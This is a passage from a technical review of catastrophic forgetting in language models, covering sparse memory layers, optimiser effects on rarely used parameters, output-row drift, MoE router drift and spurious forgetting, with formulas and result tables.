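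For each token, the layer calculates a query $q_t$, a target value $v_t$ and a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1. It reads eight of 262,144 slots and adds up their values, weighted by $s_{t,i}$, to get a prediction $\hat v_t$. After each chunk of 512 tokens, it changes the slots that the chunk read, so that a similar query would retrieve what came next:

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_t g_t\,s_{t,i}\,(v_{t+1}-\hat v_t)$$

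$N_i$ is the number of times the chunk read slot $i$, and the sum covers the tokens that read it. The update therefore moves the slot towards new content by an amount averaged over those tokens. The layer also adjusts its keys to spread the queries over more slots.

One write stores a detail only partly. If a token gives its eight slots equal weight, its gate is fully open and no other token reads those slots, the write closes an eighth of the gap between prediction and target. This may be one reason why rereading helped when Zhao and Jones hid short codes in long texts and asked small models (about 112 million parameters, not counting the memory) to find them. Models that could look far back in a text only through the memory often found fewer than 10% of the codes after one reading and more than half after two.

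In a test of longer-term memory, the layer read 4 million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including law, medicine and patents. After each field, the model's loss was measured on separate texts from all six. The loss on a field fell when the model had just read it, but reading later fields often erased the gain.

This is unsurprising given the slot counts. A chunk of 512 tokens reads at most 4,096 slots, or 1.6% of the table. Four million tokens make 32 million reads, or about 122 per slot, so each field could rewrite the whole table many times. No background score protects slots that matter for earlier fields, and the layer was designed to replace old content quickly.

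Zhao and Jones's test shows that sparse reads alone don't preserve knowledge over a long stream. They describe no dense network in this test, so we can't tell whether the sparse table forgot less than dense weights would have. Lin and colleagues used a table four times as large, and their 1,000 facts filled only a small part of it. They also tested far fewer than 24 million tokens of new text.

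## When is a rarely used parameter overwritten anyway?

A training step can change a parameter that the current text did not use. How far the parameter moves depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Some optimisers move parameters even when their gradient is zero. Some parameters that seem unused also receive a tiny gradient at every step, which an optimiser can enlarge.

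### Momentum

The plain gradient step, usually called SGD (stochastic gradient descent), leaves a memory slot with a zero gradient exactly as it was. Momentum replaces the gradient $g_t$ in that step with a running average $m$:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, m_t$$

A common value for $\beta$ is 0.9. Suppose a slot receives a gradient $g$ in one step and zero from then on. It moves by $0.1\,\eta g$ in that step, by $0.09\,\eta g$ in the next, and by 10% less in each step after that. The total is $\eta g$, the same as with SGD, but 90% of the movement happens in later steps, after the model has processed the text that caused it. After about 50 steps the slot has practically stopped moving.

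This delay does little harm to a slot that is rarely read. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (Everett and Paquette, 2026) analyses a simple model in which each example activates a feature with probability $p$. Between active batches, the parameters drift along old gradients. The effect of this drift depends on $\eta p/(1-\beta)$, the ratio of the time the momentum average retains a gradient to the time the model takes to learn the feature. When the ratio is close to zero, momentum behaves like SGD at the same learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$, $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the ratio is 0.001.

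### Adam's scaling

Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, also keeps a running average of the squared gradient, separately for each parameter:

$$v_t = \beta_2\, v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, which matters only early in training. Typical settings are $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. If a parameter's gradient is the same at every step, $\hat m$ is about $g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is about $|g|$, so the parameter moves by about $\eta$ per step, however small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values mostly cancel in $\hat m$ and the parameter hardly moves. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) therefore describes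 Adam's updates as depending mainly on how gradients change over time, rather than on their size.

Now suppose a slot has been idle for so long that both averages have faded to zero, and it then receives one gradient $g$. Then $m = 0.1g$ and $\sqrt v = \sqrt{0.001}\,|g| = 0.032\,|g|$, so the first step is 3.2 times the learning rate. Afterwards $m$ shrinks by 10% per step and $\sqrt v$ by only 0.05%, so the slot moves by about 32 learning rates in total, regardless of the size of $g$. Again, 90% of the movement happens after the read. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) proves for a simplified model that Adam's total movement between two gradients stays bounded, so an idle slot does not drift forever.

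Adam weakens the protection that a memory layer's softmax weights provide. A value's gradient is proportional to the weight with which the token read it. For the same error signal, SGD moves a slot read with weight 0.001 a five-hundredth as far as one read with weight 0.5. Adam moves both equally far if they were idle before, because it cancels out the gradient's size.

Bricken and colleagues, who call the problem "stale momentum", measured the updates that inactive neurons received in their sparse image network. Adam moved these neurons most and momentum moved them less, but even Adam's updates to them were 5 to 10 times smaller than those to active neurons. RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the average $m$, did not move inactive neurons at all. Yet the network scored only 20% on the ten-class photograph test with RMSProp, slightly worse than with Adam.

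Drift between reads therefore can't be the main cause of the damage in that network. The more likely cause is the oversized step when a neuron becomes active again. At the settings Bricken and colleagues used, RMSProp's first step after a long pause is 10 times the learning rate, because its denominator shrinks during the pause. Bricken and colleagues also blame these jumps, but explain them by a denominator that stays large, which would make the steps smaller.

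### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero, usually to keep weights small. AdamW, the version of Adam that most language-model developers use, applies it as a separate term:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_t\right)$$

When the model doesn't read a slot, only the last term remains, and after $t$ steps the slot's value is $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ times the original. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay $\lambda$ of 0.1, the slot shrinks by 0.005% per step. About 61% of its value is left after 10,000 steps, since $(1-0.00005)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, and less than 1% after 100,000. Dense weights shrink too, but each batch also sends them gradients that restore what the model needs. An idle slot gets no such gradients until the model reads it again.

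An older method adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient instead. With SGD the result is the same, but Adam also rescales the penalty, which *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) gives as the reason for separating it in AdamW. The older method shrinks an idle slot much faster, because the penalty is the slot's only gradient and always points towards zero, so Adam enlarges it to a step of about the full learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0005, a value of 0.03 would reach zero in about 60 steps once the average of old squared gradients had faded.

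The table shows how each rule affects a long-idle slot that receives one gradient of 0.001 and then none for 10,000 steps. Movements are in multiples of the learning rate. All rows use a learning rate of 0.0005, although developers usually choose a larger one for SGD.

| Optimiser | Movement in the step itself | Movement in the idle steps |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.001 | 0 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
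| Adam | 3.2 | 29 |
| AdamW, decay 0.1 | 3.2 | 29, and the value shrinks by 39% |

Rounding can hide the decay when weights are stored in BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use. An update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight can be rounded away, and the decay in this example is about 80 times smaller than that. But training software usually also keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, where the small reductions add up.

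Developers can exempt a table from weight decay. Cheng and colleagues trained the Engram tables of their models using Adam, with no weight decay and five times the normal learning rate, while the rest of the model used another optimiser, Muon. They don't explain the choice, but without weight decay, rows for rare phrases don't shrink between appearances.

Gupta and colleagues may have overlooked this problem when they trained their memory slots with AdamW. They call the unselected slots frozen because a mask sets those slots' gradients to zero, but a standard AdamW implementation still applies momentum and weight decay to them. Training ran for 11,250 steps with a learning rate of 0.0005 that gradually fell, and the paper doesn't report the weight decay. A slot that was never selected would lose about 25% of its value at a decay of 0.1, and about 3% at 0.01, PyTorch's default.

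### Updating only the rows in use

Some software updates only the rows that the current batch has read. *DyNet* (2017) describes a neural network toolkit that does this by recording every vector the model looks up. With SGD the result is identical to a full update, but with momentum and Adam it differs because a full update also moves rows with zero gradients. *DyNet* lists this difference as a caveat, but it is an advantage for preventing forgetting.

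Adam can skip updates to unused parameters in two ways, and neither behaves quite like SGD. *Product-based Neural Networks for User Response Prediction over Multi-field Categorical Data* (2018) proposes letting both averages fade as usual but applying the step only to parameters that the model used. A row then can't drift while idle, but its first step after a long pause is still 3.2 times the learning rate. PyTorch's SparseAdam also pauses the averages for idle rows. This avoids the large first step, but 90% of the new $m$ then comes from gradients that may be thousands of steps old. Bricken and colleagues suggested sparse optimisers as an alternative to SGD but did not test whether they reduce forgetting.

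### From AdamW to SGD in sparse memory finetuning

Lin and colleagues first used AdamW for all their methods, then noticed that its scaling, momentum and decay can interact with sparsity "in unexpected ways". Switching sparse memory finetuning to SGD reduced forgetting. They give no figures for the memory model under AdamW, so the size of this improvement is unknown.

The table combines the main results for learning 1,000 trivia facts with the dense model's SGD results, which come from an appendix. The AdamW probe scores are estimates based on the reported relative drops.

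| Method | Optimiser | F1 on the new facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | AdamW | above 0.7 | about 0.015 |
| Full finetuning | SGD, learning rate 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Full finetuning | SGD, learning rate 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | AdamW | above 0.7 | about 0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | SGD, learning rate 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | SGD, learning rate 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
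| Sparse memory | SGD | above 0.7 | just under 0.15 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the dense model forgot less with SGD than with AdamW but also learned less. For full finetuning, this is true only at the lower learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.2, the model learned less than with AdamW and kept no more of its NaturalQuestions score. This is not surprising, since dense weights have no idle periods in which SGD could protect them.

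The two kinds of model also need very different learning rates with SGD. Lin and colleagues trained the memory slots at rates of 2 and 5, but a rate of 2 reduced the dense model's scores to zero. A slot's gradient is multiplied by its small softmax weight, which probably explains much of this difference.

They did not test which feature of AdamW harmed the memory model. Weight decay was probably a minor factor, because 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay of 0.1 would shrink an idle slot by only 5%. Adam's scaling seems a more likely cause, since it would give large updates even to selected slots that the new fact hardly used.

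Switching optimisers may also cause some forgetting by itself. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full finetuning causes less forgetting when it uses the same optimiser as pretraining. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), small models pretrained with AdamW forgot 1.6 to 2.1 times as much when finetuned with Muon-based methods as with AdamW. If the same holds for SGD, the switch may have hidden part of SGD's benefit for the dense models.

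### Output rows for words that the new text lacks

A transformer has two tables with one row per vocabulary token. The input table turns each token into a vector, and the model reads a row only when its token occurs. The output table produces the logit of each token $t$, which is $h\cdot w_t$, where $h$ is the model's final vector and $w_t$ is the token's row. If the model predicts token $t$ with probability $p_t$, the gradient for its row is $(p_t - 1)h$ when the token comes next and $p_t h$ otherwise. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every output row receives a gradient at every position. Everett and Paquette confirmed the difference in Pythia-70M, a small language model. For one batch, only the input rows of tokens in the batch had gradients, whereas all output rows had one, mostly very small.

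*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) argues that much of the forgetting in continued pretraining comes from these small gradients. When a model trains on Korean text, most English words almost never come next. Their output rows receive only the $p_t h$ part, which always lowers their scores. The final vectors have much in common, so these gradients point in similar directions from step to step, and Adam enlarges them.

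Suppose a weight in such a row has a gradient of one millionth at each of 1,000 steps, and the learning rate is 0.0001. In total, SGD moves the weight by 0.0000001 and Adam moves it by about 0.1, roughly a million times as far.

The measurements fit this explanation. In three Korean runs, 66% to 81% of the squared movement of the rows for absent tokens was in a single direction, compared with 3% to 13% for frequent tokens. In the five models with separate input and output tables, 35% to 51% of the input parameters had never received a gradient by the end of training, while every output parameter had received at least one.

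### Freezing one part at a time

To find out which parameters cause forgetting, Han and colleagues froze one group at its original values and trained everything else. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and code after training on 40 million tokens of Korean. The first two columns show the share of forgetting prevented by freezing the parameters with the smallest gradients in each table. The third column is a control in which they froze the same number of parameters in the rest of the model as in the output table. The last column gives the result for the most effective group in the rest of the model, chosen by gradient size, with the loss of new learning in brackets.

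| Model | Output table | Input table | Same number elsewhere | Most effective group elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31% | 1% | 11% | 56% (41%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 34% | −2% | 0% | 44% (24%) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37% | −1% | 3% | 57% (14%) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31% | 0% | 4% | 37% (9%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51% | shared with output | 12% | 27% (36%) |

Freezing the output parameters prevented about a third to a half of the forgetting, while freezing the corresponding input parameters had no effect on forgetting. The paper's claim that forgetting and learning occupy separate parts of the model is too strong, because in four of the five models, freezing some group outside the two tables prevented more forgetting than freezing the output parameters did. Unlike those groups, the output parameters could be frozen without reducing new learning.

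Weight decay contributed little to this, since turning it off made no clear difference in the two models tested. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, idle weights shrink by only 1% per thousand steps, so decay matters mainly in long runs.

### Raising epsilon

The proposed remedy is to raise Adam's $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output table only. For a steady gradient $g$, this multiplies each step by roughly $|g|/(|g|+\varepsilon)$. The weight with a gradient of one millionth then moves by 0.001 over 1,000 steps instead of 0.1, while weights with gradients much larger than $\varepsilon$ move almost as before.

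In seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting, and new learning rose slightly. An eighth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed during training at its best learning rate, and the change made its forgetting 22% worse. Han and colleagues therefore left it out of the range. At a lower learning rate, the change prevented 73% of its forgetting. Results for Pythia-410M also varied widely between runs. The change prevented an average of 44% of its forgetting over three runs, but 33% over six, with 7% less new learning.

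A higher $\varepsilon$ also reduced the drop in benchmark scores. After training on mathematical text, Pythia-6.9B lost an average of 3.2 points across five common tests, compared with 0.5 points with the higher $\varepsilon$. That comparison used a smaller increase, to $10^{-5}$, and mixed 1% of old data into the training.

Two other methods worked about as well. One froze the rows of tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. The other updated a row only in steps where its token occurred in the batch, so output rows behaved much like input rows. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, each of the three methods prevented 70% to 71% of the forgetting.

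A rarely used parameter is therefore well protected only if unrelated text gives it a gradient of exactly zero and the optimiser leaves parameters with zero gradients unchanged. The values in a memory layer get zero gradient from any text that does not read them, and SGD without decay then leaves them unchanged. Output rows are less protected, as is any other parameter that receives even a faint gradient from every text, because Adam removes most of the protection that a small gradient would give.

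### When output rows matter

Output rows matter most when the new text lacks the old vocabulary. Han and colleagues measured the share of positions in the old text whose correct token was rare in the new text. For Pythia-410M, this share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. Forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on the old text, increased in the same order, from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.66. However, the Korean run used a higher learning rate. At that rate, training on code raised the old loss by 0.32, so with equal learning rates Korean caused about twice as much forgetting as code.

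With English instructions, which use words similar to those in the old text, raising $\varepsilon$ for the output table prevented only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Freezing the FFNs prevented 28% to 45%, but reduced the new learning by 4% to 15%.

Han and colleagues tried to repair the output rows after training by subtracting the shared direction of movement from the trained rows, but this recovered less than 5% of the lost performance. They suggest that other changes in the same rows compensated for the drift during training, and that a later edit upsets this balance.

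Changes to the output rows could also explain part of the gap between full finetuning and sparse memory finetuning. A thousand trivia facts contain few distinct words, so most of the vocabulary was rare in Lin and colleagues' training data. Sparse memory finetuning freezes the output table, while full finetuning with AdamW updates it. But this can't be the main explanation, because the model still forgot heavily in their LoRA runs, which changed only the attention and FFN matrices.

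## What can be lost even when the stored values do not change?

A model can lose a fact while every number that stores it stays the same. A value in a memory table helps only if the model still selects its slot and the later layers still turn the value into the right word. Both steps depend on other parameters, which further training can change.

### Three ways to lose a stored fact

Let $s_i$ be the weight with which a text reads slot $i$ (zero for slots it does not read), and let a prime mark a quantity after further training. The result of the lookup then changes by

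$$y'-y=\sum_i s_i\,(V'_i-V_i)+\sum_i (s'_i-s_i)\,V'_i$$

The first sum is the effect of overwritten values. The second is the effect of reading the table with different weights, and it is usually nonzero even if no value changes. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* uses the same split for an ordinary weight matrix.

The weights used to read the stored values change if the query changes. The model computes the query from a vector that depends on all earlier layers, so training any of them can make the same text select different slots. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 4 logits, and 100 slots contribute equally to that lead. If the new query selects only 50 of those slots and the replacements contribute nothing to the lead, the lead falls to 2 logits and the probability of the right answer falls from 98% to 88%. If it selects only 10 of them, the probability falls to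 60%.

The weights also change if the keys move, because the same query then scores the slots differently. In an MoE, the router plays the role of the keys. Engram tables avoid both problems, since the row numbers depend only on the text.

Finally, later layers can start to use the same output differently. In a memory layer, these changes can begin in the gate, any layer above it, or the output table. Engram's rows are also vulnerable to this.

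All three were possible when Lin and colleagues finetuned every parameter of their memory model. That run forgot far more than any run that trained only memory values, so most of the damage came from changes to the rest of the model. The result does not show how much of the old knowledge was still in the table. Restoring the original dense weights while keeping the finetuned values would test this directly, but they report no such test.

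Sparse memory finetuning freezes the keys and all dense weights. Lin and colleagues' model has a single memory layer, so a given text always reads the same slots and weights them the same way. Gupta and colleagues' model has memory at layers 6, 12 and 18. New values at layer 6 change the vectors that reach layers 12 and 18, so the queries there can change even though the query projections are frozen.

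Attention also carries changes from one token to later ones, so a text's result stays exactly the same only if none of its tokens read a changed slot. A 20-token question makes 2,560 reads in Lin and colleagues' model. If reads were random, about 1.2 of them would hit the 500 slots trained for a single new fact. The real number should be lower, because the method for choosing which slots to train favours those that general text rarely reads.

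### How far a model's internal vectors move

Representation drift is a change, caused by further training, in the internal vectors a model computes for the same input. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* measures it in the experiment where Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer MoE, learned to inflect words in seven languages. Training updated only the model's word-sequence table, a single LoRA, or a fresh LoRA for each language that was then merged into the weights.

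Each language got 125 training steps with 40 examples each. The table method changed 51,000 to 150,000 rows per language, or 8 to 24 million numbers, while a LoRA had 2.79 billion trainable parameters. After each language, the researcher recorded the vectors for a fixed set of texts: 128 maths problems, 64 programming problems and 64 test words from every language learned so far. With $h(x)$ for the vector that enters the output table at the end of prompt $x$, drift is

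$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_x \lVert h_{\text{after}}(x)-h_{\text{before}}(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert h_{\text{before}}(x)\rVert^2}}$$

The drift was almost entirely a change in direction rather than length. A drift of 26% corresponds to a turn of about 15 degrees, and a drift of 97% to a turn of about 60 degrees.

Drift on the maths and programming problems is measured from the original model. For a learned language, it is measured from the model just after it learned that language, so it captures the effect of later languages on it. The last two rows of the table are averages over the first six languages, since no language followed the seventh.

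| | Table only | One LoRA | Merged LoRAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on maths problems | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Drift on programming problems | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Drift on languages learned earlier | 39% | 38% | 30% |
| Rise in loss on those languages | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

On general text, training only the table moved the vectors a quarter to half as much as LoRA did. The drift also stopped growing. On maths problems it was 25% after the first language and stayed between 21% and 26% after that, while with the single LoRA it rose from 46% to 97%.

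The table stayed stable because changes from different rounds cancelled each other. Its final drift on maths problems was 26%, but the sizes of the seven rounds of changes imply it would have been 69% if they had pointed in unrelated directions. Later rounds probably replaced earlier changes in the same rows, which would keep the total change small for general text but erase part of what the table had stored from earlier languages.

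Some of the difference also arises because the table learned less. Over the whole run, the correct first token's lead over the highest-scoring wrong token grew by a median of 2.2 logits with the table, compared with 4.1 and 4.4 with the LoRAs.

### Interference between facts in the same table

The table did no better than the single LoRA on the languages it had learned. Each language shared only 1,277 to 4,911 rows with earlier ones, so a small number of rows must have caused most of the interference. These were probably the rows for the chat format. Every training prompt ended with the same markers, so training on each language rewrote the rows that the model reads just before it answers.

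The layer-by-layer measurements fit this explanation. The model reads the table at layer 2. By layer 9, the vectors for earlier languages had moved by 31% and those for maths problems by only 4%.

The low drift on the maths and programming problems may understate the drift in chats, because the problems contained no chat markers. A user who asks a maths question in a chat would activate the rewritten rows. A background score like that of Lin and colleagues could protect these rows, but only if the background corpus included chats. Lin and colleagues used web text, in which chat markers hardly occur, so their method would classify these rows as specific knowledge and train them first.

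Drift is not the same as forgetting. Because all three methods kept the output table frozen, the lead $m$ of the right token $y$ over a rival $c$ changes by exactly

$$m' = m + (w_y-w_c)\cdot(h'-h)$$

where $w_y$ and $w_c$ are the two tokens' output rows. If the lead is 3 and the rows differ by a vector of length 1.5, the internal vector has to move at least 2 units towards the rival before the answer changes. A move at right angles to that direction does no harm to this pair, however large it is.

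Across the 18 combinations of method and language, drift on a language's own words had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in that language's loss. Drift on general text did not predict which method forgot most of the languages.

A second experiment used Llama 3 8B, which has no such table, so the researcher added an empty one. The pattern was similar. General text drifted by 6% with the table, 51% with the single LoRA and 30% with the merged LoRAs, but the loss on earlier languages still rose by 0.69, 0.89 and 0.46 respectively. The merged LoRAs trained on more examples than the other two methods, so their smaller rise in loss is not a fair comparison. The added table affected general text less than Qwen's did, which makes sense because it started empty, whereas Qwen's already held knowledge from pretraining.

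### When the router changes

Sparse activation alone does not prevent forgetting in MoE models. To find the cause, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, added a router and several small LoRA experts to the FFN layers of a model that handles images and text. They trained it on eight tasks in turn and saved the router and experts after each task.

They first gave the later routers inputs from the first task. With each new task, the routers' distribution of these inputs over the experts moved further from the original. They call this router drift. Next they froze the experts from each later stage and retrained only the router on the first task. Accuracy did not return to its original level, and it was lower for later stages, with sharp drops after the second and fifth tasks, so the experts had changed too. Both sums in the formula at the start of this section therefore contributed to the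 forgetting.

Vyas (2025), in *MoB*, attributes more of the forgetting to the router. In a small test, a model learned handwritten digits two at a time. An MoE with four experts and a learned router scored 19.5%, no better than ordinary finetuning at 19.8%. Sending each batch to a random expert gave 46%. Vyas concludes that the router forgot where to send the old digits. The scores alone do not establish this, since the router may also have sent most new digits to the experts that held the old ones. Vyas's method, in which experts bid for each batch, scored 89%, but the bid depends on the correct answer, which a model does not have when it is in use.

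*LEGO* reports that training on a new domain can overwrite the router of an MoE language model. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *PASs-MoE* that a router and its experts can drift jointly away from their early specialisation.

Large-scale continued pretraining looks much less harmful. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained four MoEs, each with 2 billion parameters, 500 million of them active, on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens of German or code. To monitor the routers, they recorded the largest share of tokens that any one expert in a layer received. That share stayed under control after the change of data, even without replay of old text.

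The strongest of the four designs also kept its English skills. After further training on German, with 40% of each batch drawn from the old text, it averaged 53.6% on English benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for a copy trained from scratch on both datasets. For a dense model the figures were 48.2% and 48.4%. Sparse routing therefore caused no extra forgetting here, but this much replay makes the test easy.

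A balanced load is also weak evidence that tokens still go to the same experts. If two experts swapped all their tokens, the load would be just as balanced, but each of those tokens would reach the wrong expert.

In *Why Routers Freeze*, Dhir, Cevher and Vankadara analysed MoEs theoretically, in the limit of very wide layers. They found that with the standard way of scaling weights, the router's scores become extreme after a single step and its gradients vanish. If something similar happens in real models, the router would stop learning early, which would limit router drift. This link is speculative. They treat the effect as a training problem to fix.

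### Many kinds of token on one route

Even a stable router can send unlike tokens to the same experts. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the attention step before the router. The attention heads collect different information about a token, and the layer merges their results into one vector. The router has to choose experts based on that vector.

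They trained simple classifiers on the merged vector in Qwen3-0.6B and could read four properties from it at once: the subject area, the stance of the text, how common the token is, and its position. They then measured how many combinations of these properties share a route. If a fraction $p_c$ of the old-task tokens on a route has combination $c$, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

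Four equally common combinations give a value of 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the tokens and the others for 10% each, the value is 1.9. After further training, loss on old tasks rose more for routes with higher values.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the gradients, which point in similar directions for tokens with the same combination and in nearly unrelated directions for tokens with different combinations. This explanation is incomplete because, by the first-order interference formula, a step at right angles to an old example's gradient leaves that example's loss unchanged. Forgetting requires conflicting gradients, and there could be many of these even if the average similarity is near zero. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not complete the explanation, because it assumes that training is likely to harm most combinations.

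Their remedy has more direct support. They cut the merged vector into slices, one per head, and gave each slice its own router and experts. On TRACE, the sequence of eight language tasks, Qwen3-0.6B lost an average of 19.0 points on earlier tasks with a single LoRA, 11.2 with standard routed LoRA experts, and 4.5 with separate routing for each slice.

The number of possible routes does not fully explain the benefit of routing each slice separately. Eight slices with a choice of four experts each allow 65,536 combinations. A standard router that picks 5 of 26 experts allows 65,780, yet it lost 9.3 points with the same number of parameters. In the larger Qwen3-8B, however, separate routing helped little, with a loss of 5.1 points compared with 5.5 for standard routing.

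A memory layer also computes its query from the merged vector, but it picks 128 slots out of a million instead of a few experts out of dozens, so dissimilar tokens should share parameters much less often.

### Making attention sparse too

In ordinary MoEs and memory models, every token still passes through the same attention weights. In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) propose NESTOR, a design in which the attention weights are sparsely activated too. Each layer has eight columns, each with its own attention weights and experts. A router sends each token to some of the columns, and in each of those the token attends only to earlier tokens in the same column. A second router then picks experts within the column. Each token keeps the same columns for several layers in a row. It uses three columns near the input and more in later layers,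 up to all eight at the end.

Chu and colleagues show in a simplified linear model why this could reduce forgetting. If attention uses one shared matrix to extract information for all domains, training on a new domain changes that matrix for the old domains too. The harm grows with the overlap between the directions the old and new domains read from it. If each domain has its own column, training on a new domain doesn't change the others. They add that freezing the shared matrix would also remove this forgetting without limiting what the simplified model can represent.

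The effect in real models was small. NESTOR, an MoE and a dense model, all with similar pretraining losses, were trained further on half a billion tokens each of books, maths, code or German, and learned the new material about equally well. NESTOR's loss on the original web text rose 3% less than the MoE's, and the dense model's rose 21% more than the MoE's. Mixing in 25% old text cut forgetting by about 70% in all three models and reduced new learning by about 6%. Each setting had only one run, so the 3% difference could be chance.

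The gain is small partly because the columns are not very sparse. An average column handles three tokens in eight near the input and every token in the last layers, whereas a memory slot handles about one token in 8,000. Some experts also belong to every column.

Freezing a router does not keep routes fixed if the router's inputs can change. In this experiment, Chu and colleagues froze the routers of both sparse models but trained the attention weights and experts. This changed the routers' inputs, so the same token could still go to different experts. Similarly, a memory layer with frozen keys can retrieve different values for the same token if the layers below it continue to train.

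### Erased or only out of reach?

Spurious forgetting happens when a model loses access to a fact that is still in its weights. Training or a small change can restore access without showing the model the fact again. Palit and colleagues attribute spurious forgetting to the shift that all old facts share, not to the slow erosion of individual facts.

Their analysis explains why the hidden facts sometimes come back. A transformer rescales its final vector to a standard length before the vector reaches the output table. If training adds the same shift to every vector, the rescaling shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. If the shift is three times as long as that part and at right angles to it, that part's length falls to 32% of the whole vector's.

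In their simplest model, the length $s$ of the shift follows, to leading order,

$$\dot s=\alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}}-s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overlap between the facts' keys, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\sigma$ is the length of the individual part. The quantity $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the new facts' right answers over the model's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts.

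At first, the shared direction helps by steering the model towards the right group of answers. The individual parts still point to wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and the shift keeps growing. Once the model has learned the new facts, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ turns positive. The shift now interferes with the new facts too, so training shrinks it, and the model recovers many old facts. When Palit and colleagues removed the rescaling step, the model never recovered the old facts.

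There is other evidence that the old facts survive the collapse. At the lowest point of the collapse, the simple model still ranked most old answers first within their own group. In the transformer, changing the learning rate and batch size changed the number of training steps to reach the low point by a factor of three, but the low point always came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, so some of the forgetting that people attribute to high learning rates may be temporary.

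This affects how to interpret the comparisons with sparse memory. Lin and colleagues scored their fully finetuned dense model at fixed points in a stream of 1,000 facts. Some of its 89% drop on NaturalQuestions may have been a loss of access that longer training, or removing one direction from each weight update, would have reversed. But the recovery starts only once a model has learned its new facts, and a model that keeps receiving unfamiliar ones may never reach that point.

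If most forgetting is a loss of access, sparse memory finetuning may help mainly by freezing the dense weights. In Palit and colleagues' transformer, which had attention layers but no FFNs, the common shift came mostly from the attention weights that write information into the tokens' vectors. Sparse memory finetuning does not train those weights. If most forgetting is erosion, the small overlap between memory slots matters more, because it limits the changes specific to each fact.

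A memory table can also cause a common shift itself, through slots or rows that nearly every text reads. The chat-format rows in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may be an example, since every language task read them and every later task changed them. One could test this by restoring those few rows to their earlier values after training. If performance on the old languages recovered, the knowledge was still stored but the model could not use it, and protecting those rows would prevent much of the interference. If it did not recover, the tasks must be overwriting one another in the rows that hold the words. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* suggests keeping the shared rows fixed, but does not include this experiment.

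## How does sparse memory compare with other ways to limit forgetting?

Sparse memory finetuning limits forgetting mainly because old and new texts share few of the slots it trains. Most other methods don't reduce that overlap, but instead take smaller steps, counteract conflicts between old and new gradients, or store the new knowledge elsewhere. Lin and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues compared sparse memory finetuning only with full finetuning and LoRA, and *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* compared it only with full finetuning. Ranking it against the other methods therefore means relying on separate experiments with different models and tests.

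| Method | How it limits the damage | Main cost | Compared with sparse memory finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | adds gradients from old data, which counteract the conflict | extra training on old or generated text | no |
| Weight penalties | shrink the steps of important weights | a score and an old value for every weight | no |
| New or reserved parameters | keep the old weights frozen | the model grows or fills up | no |
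| LoRA | restricts the directions in which weights can move | little | in two studies |
| Reinforcement learning, self-distillation | make the errors smaller | the model must generate its own training text | no |
| Retrieval | leaves all weights unchanged | a search and a longer prompt for every question | no |
| Sparse updates in a dense model | move only a few weights | someone has to find the right weights | no |

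### Replay

Replay adds the loss on old data, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the loss on new data. To first order, one training step then changes the old loss by

$$\Delta L_o \approx -\eta\,\bigl(\nabla L_o\cdot\nabla L_n + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla L_o\rVert^2\bigr)$$

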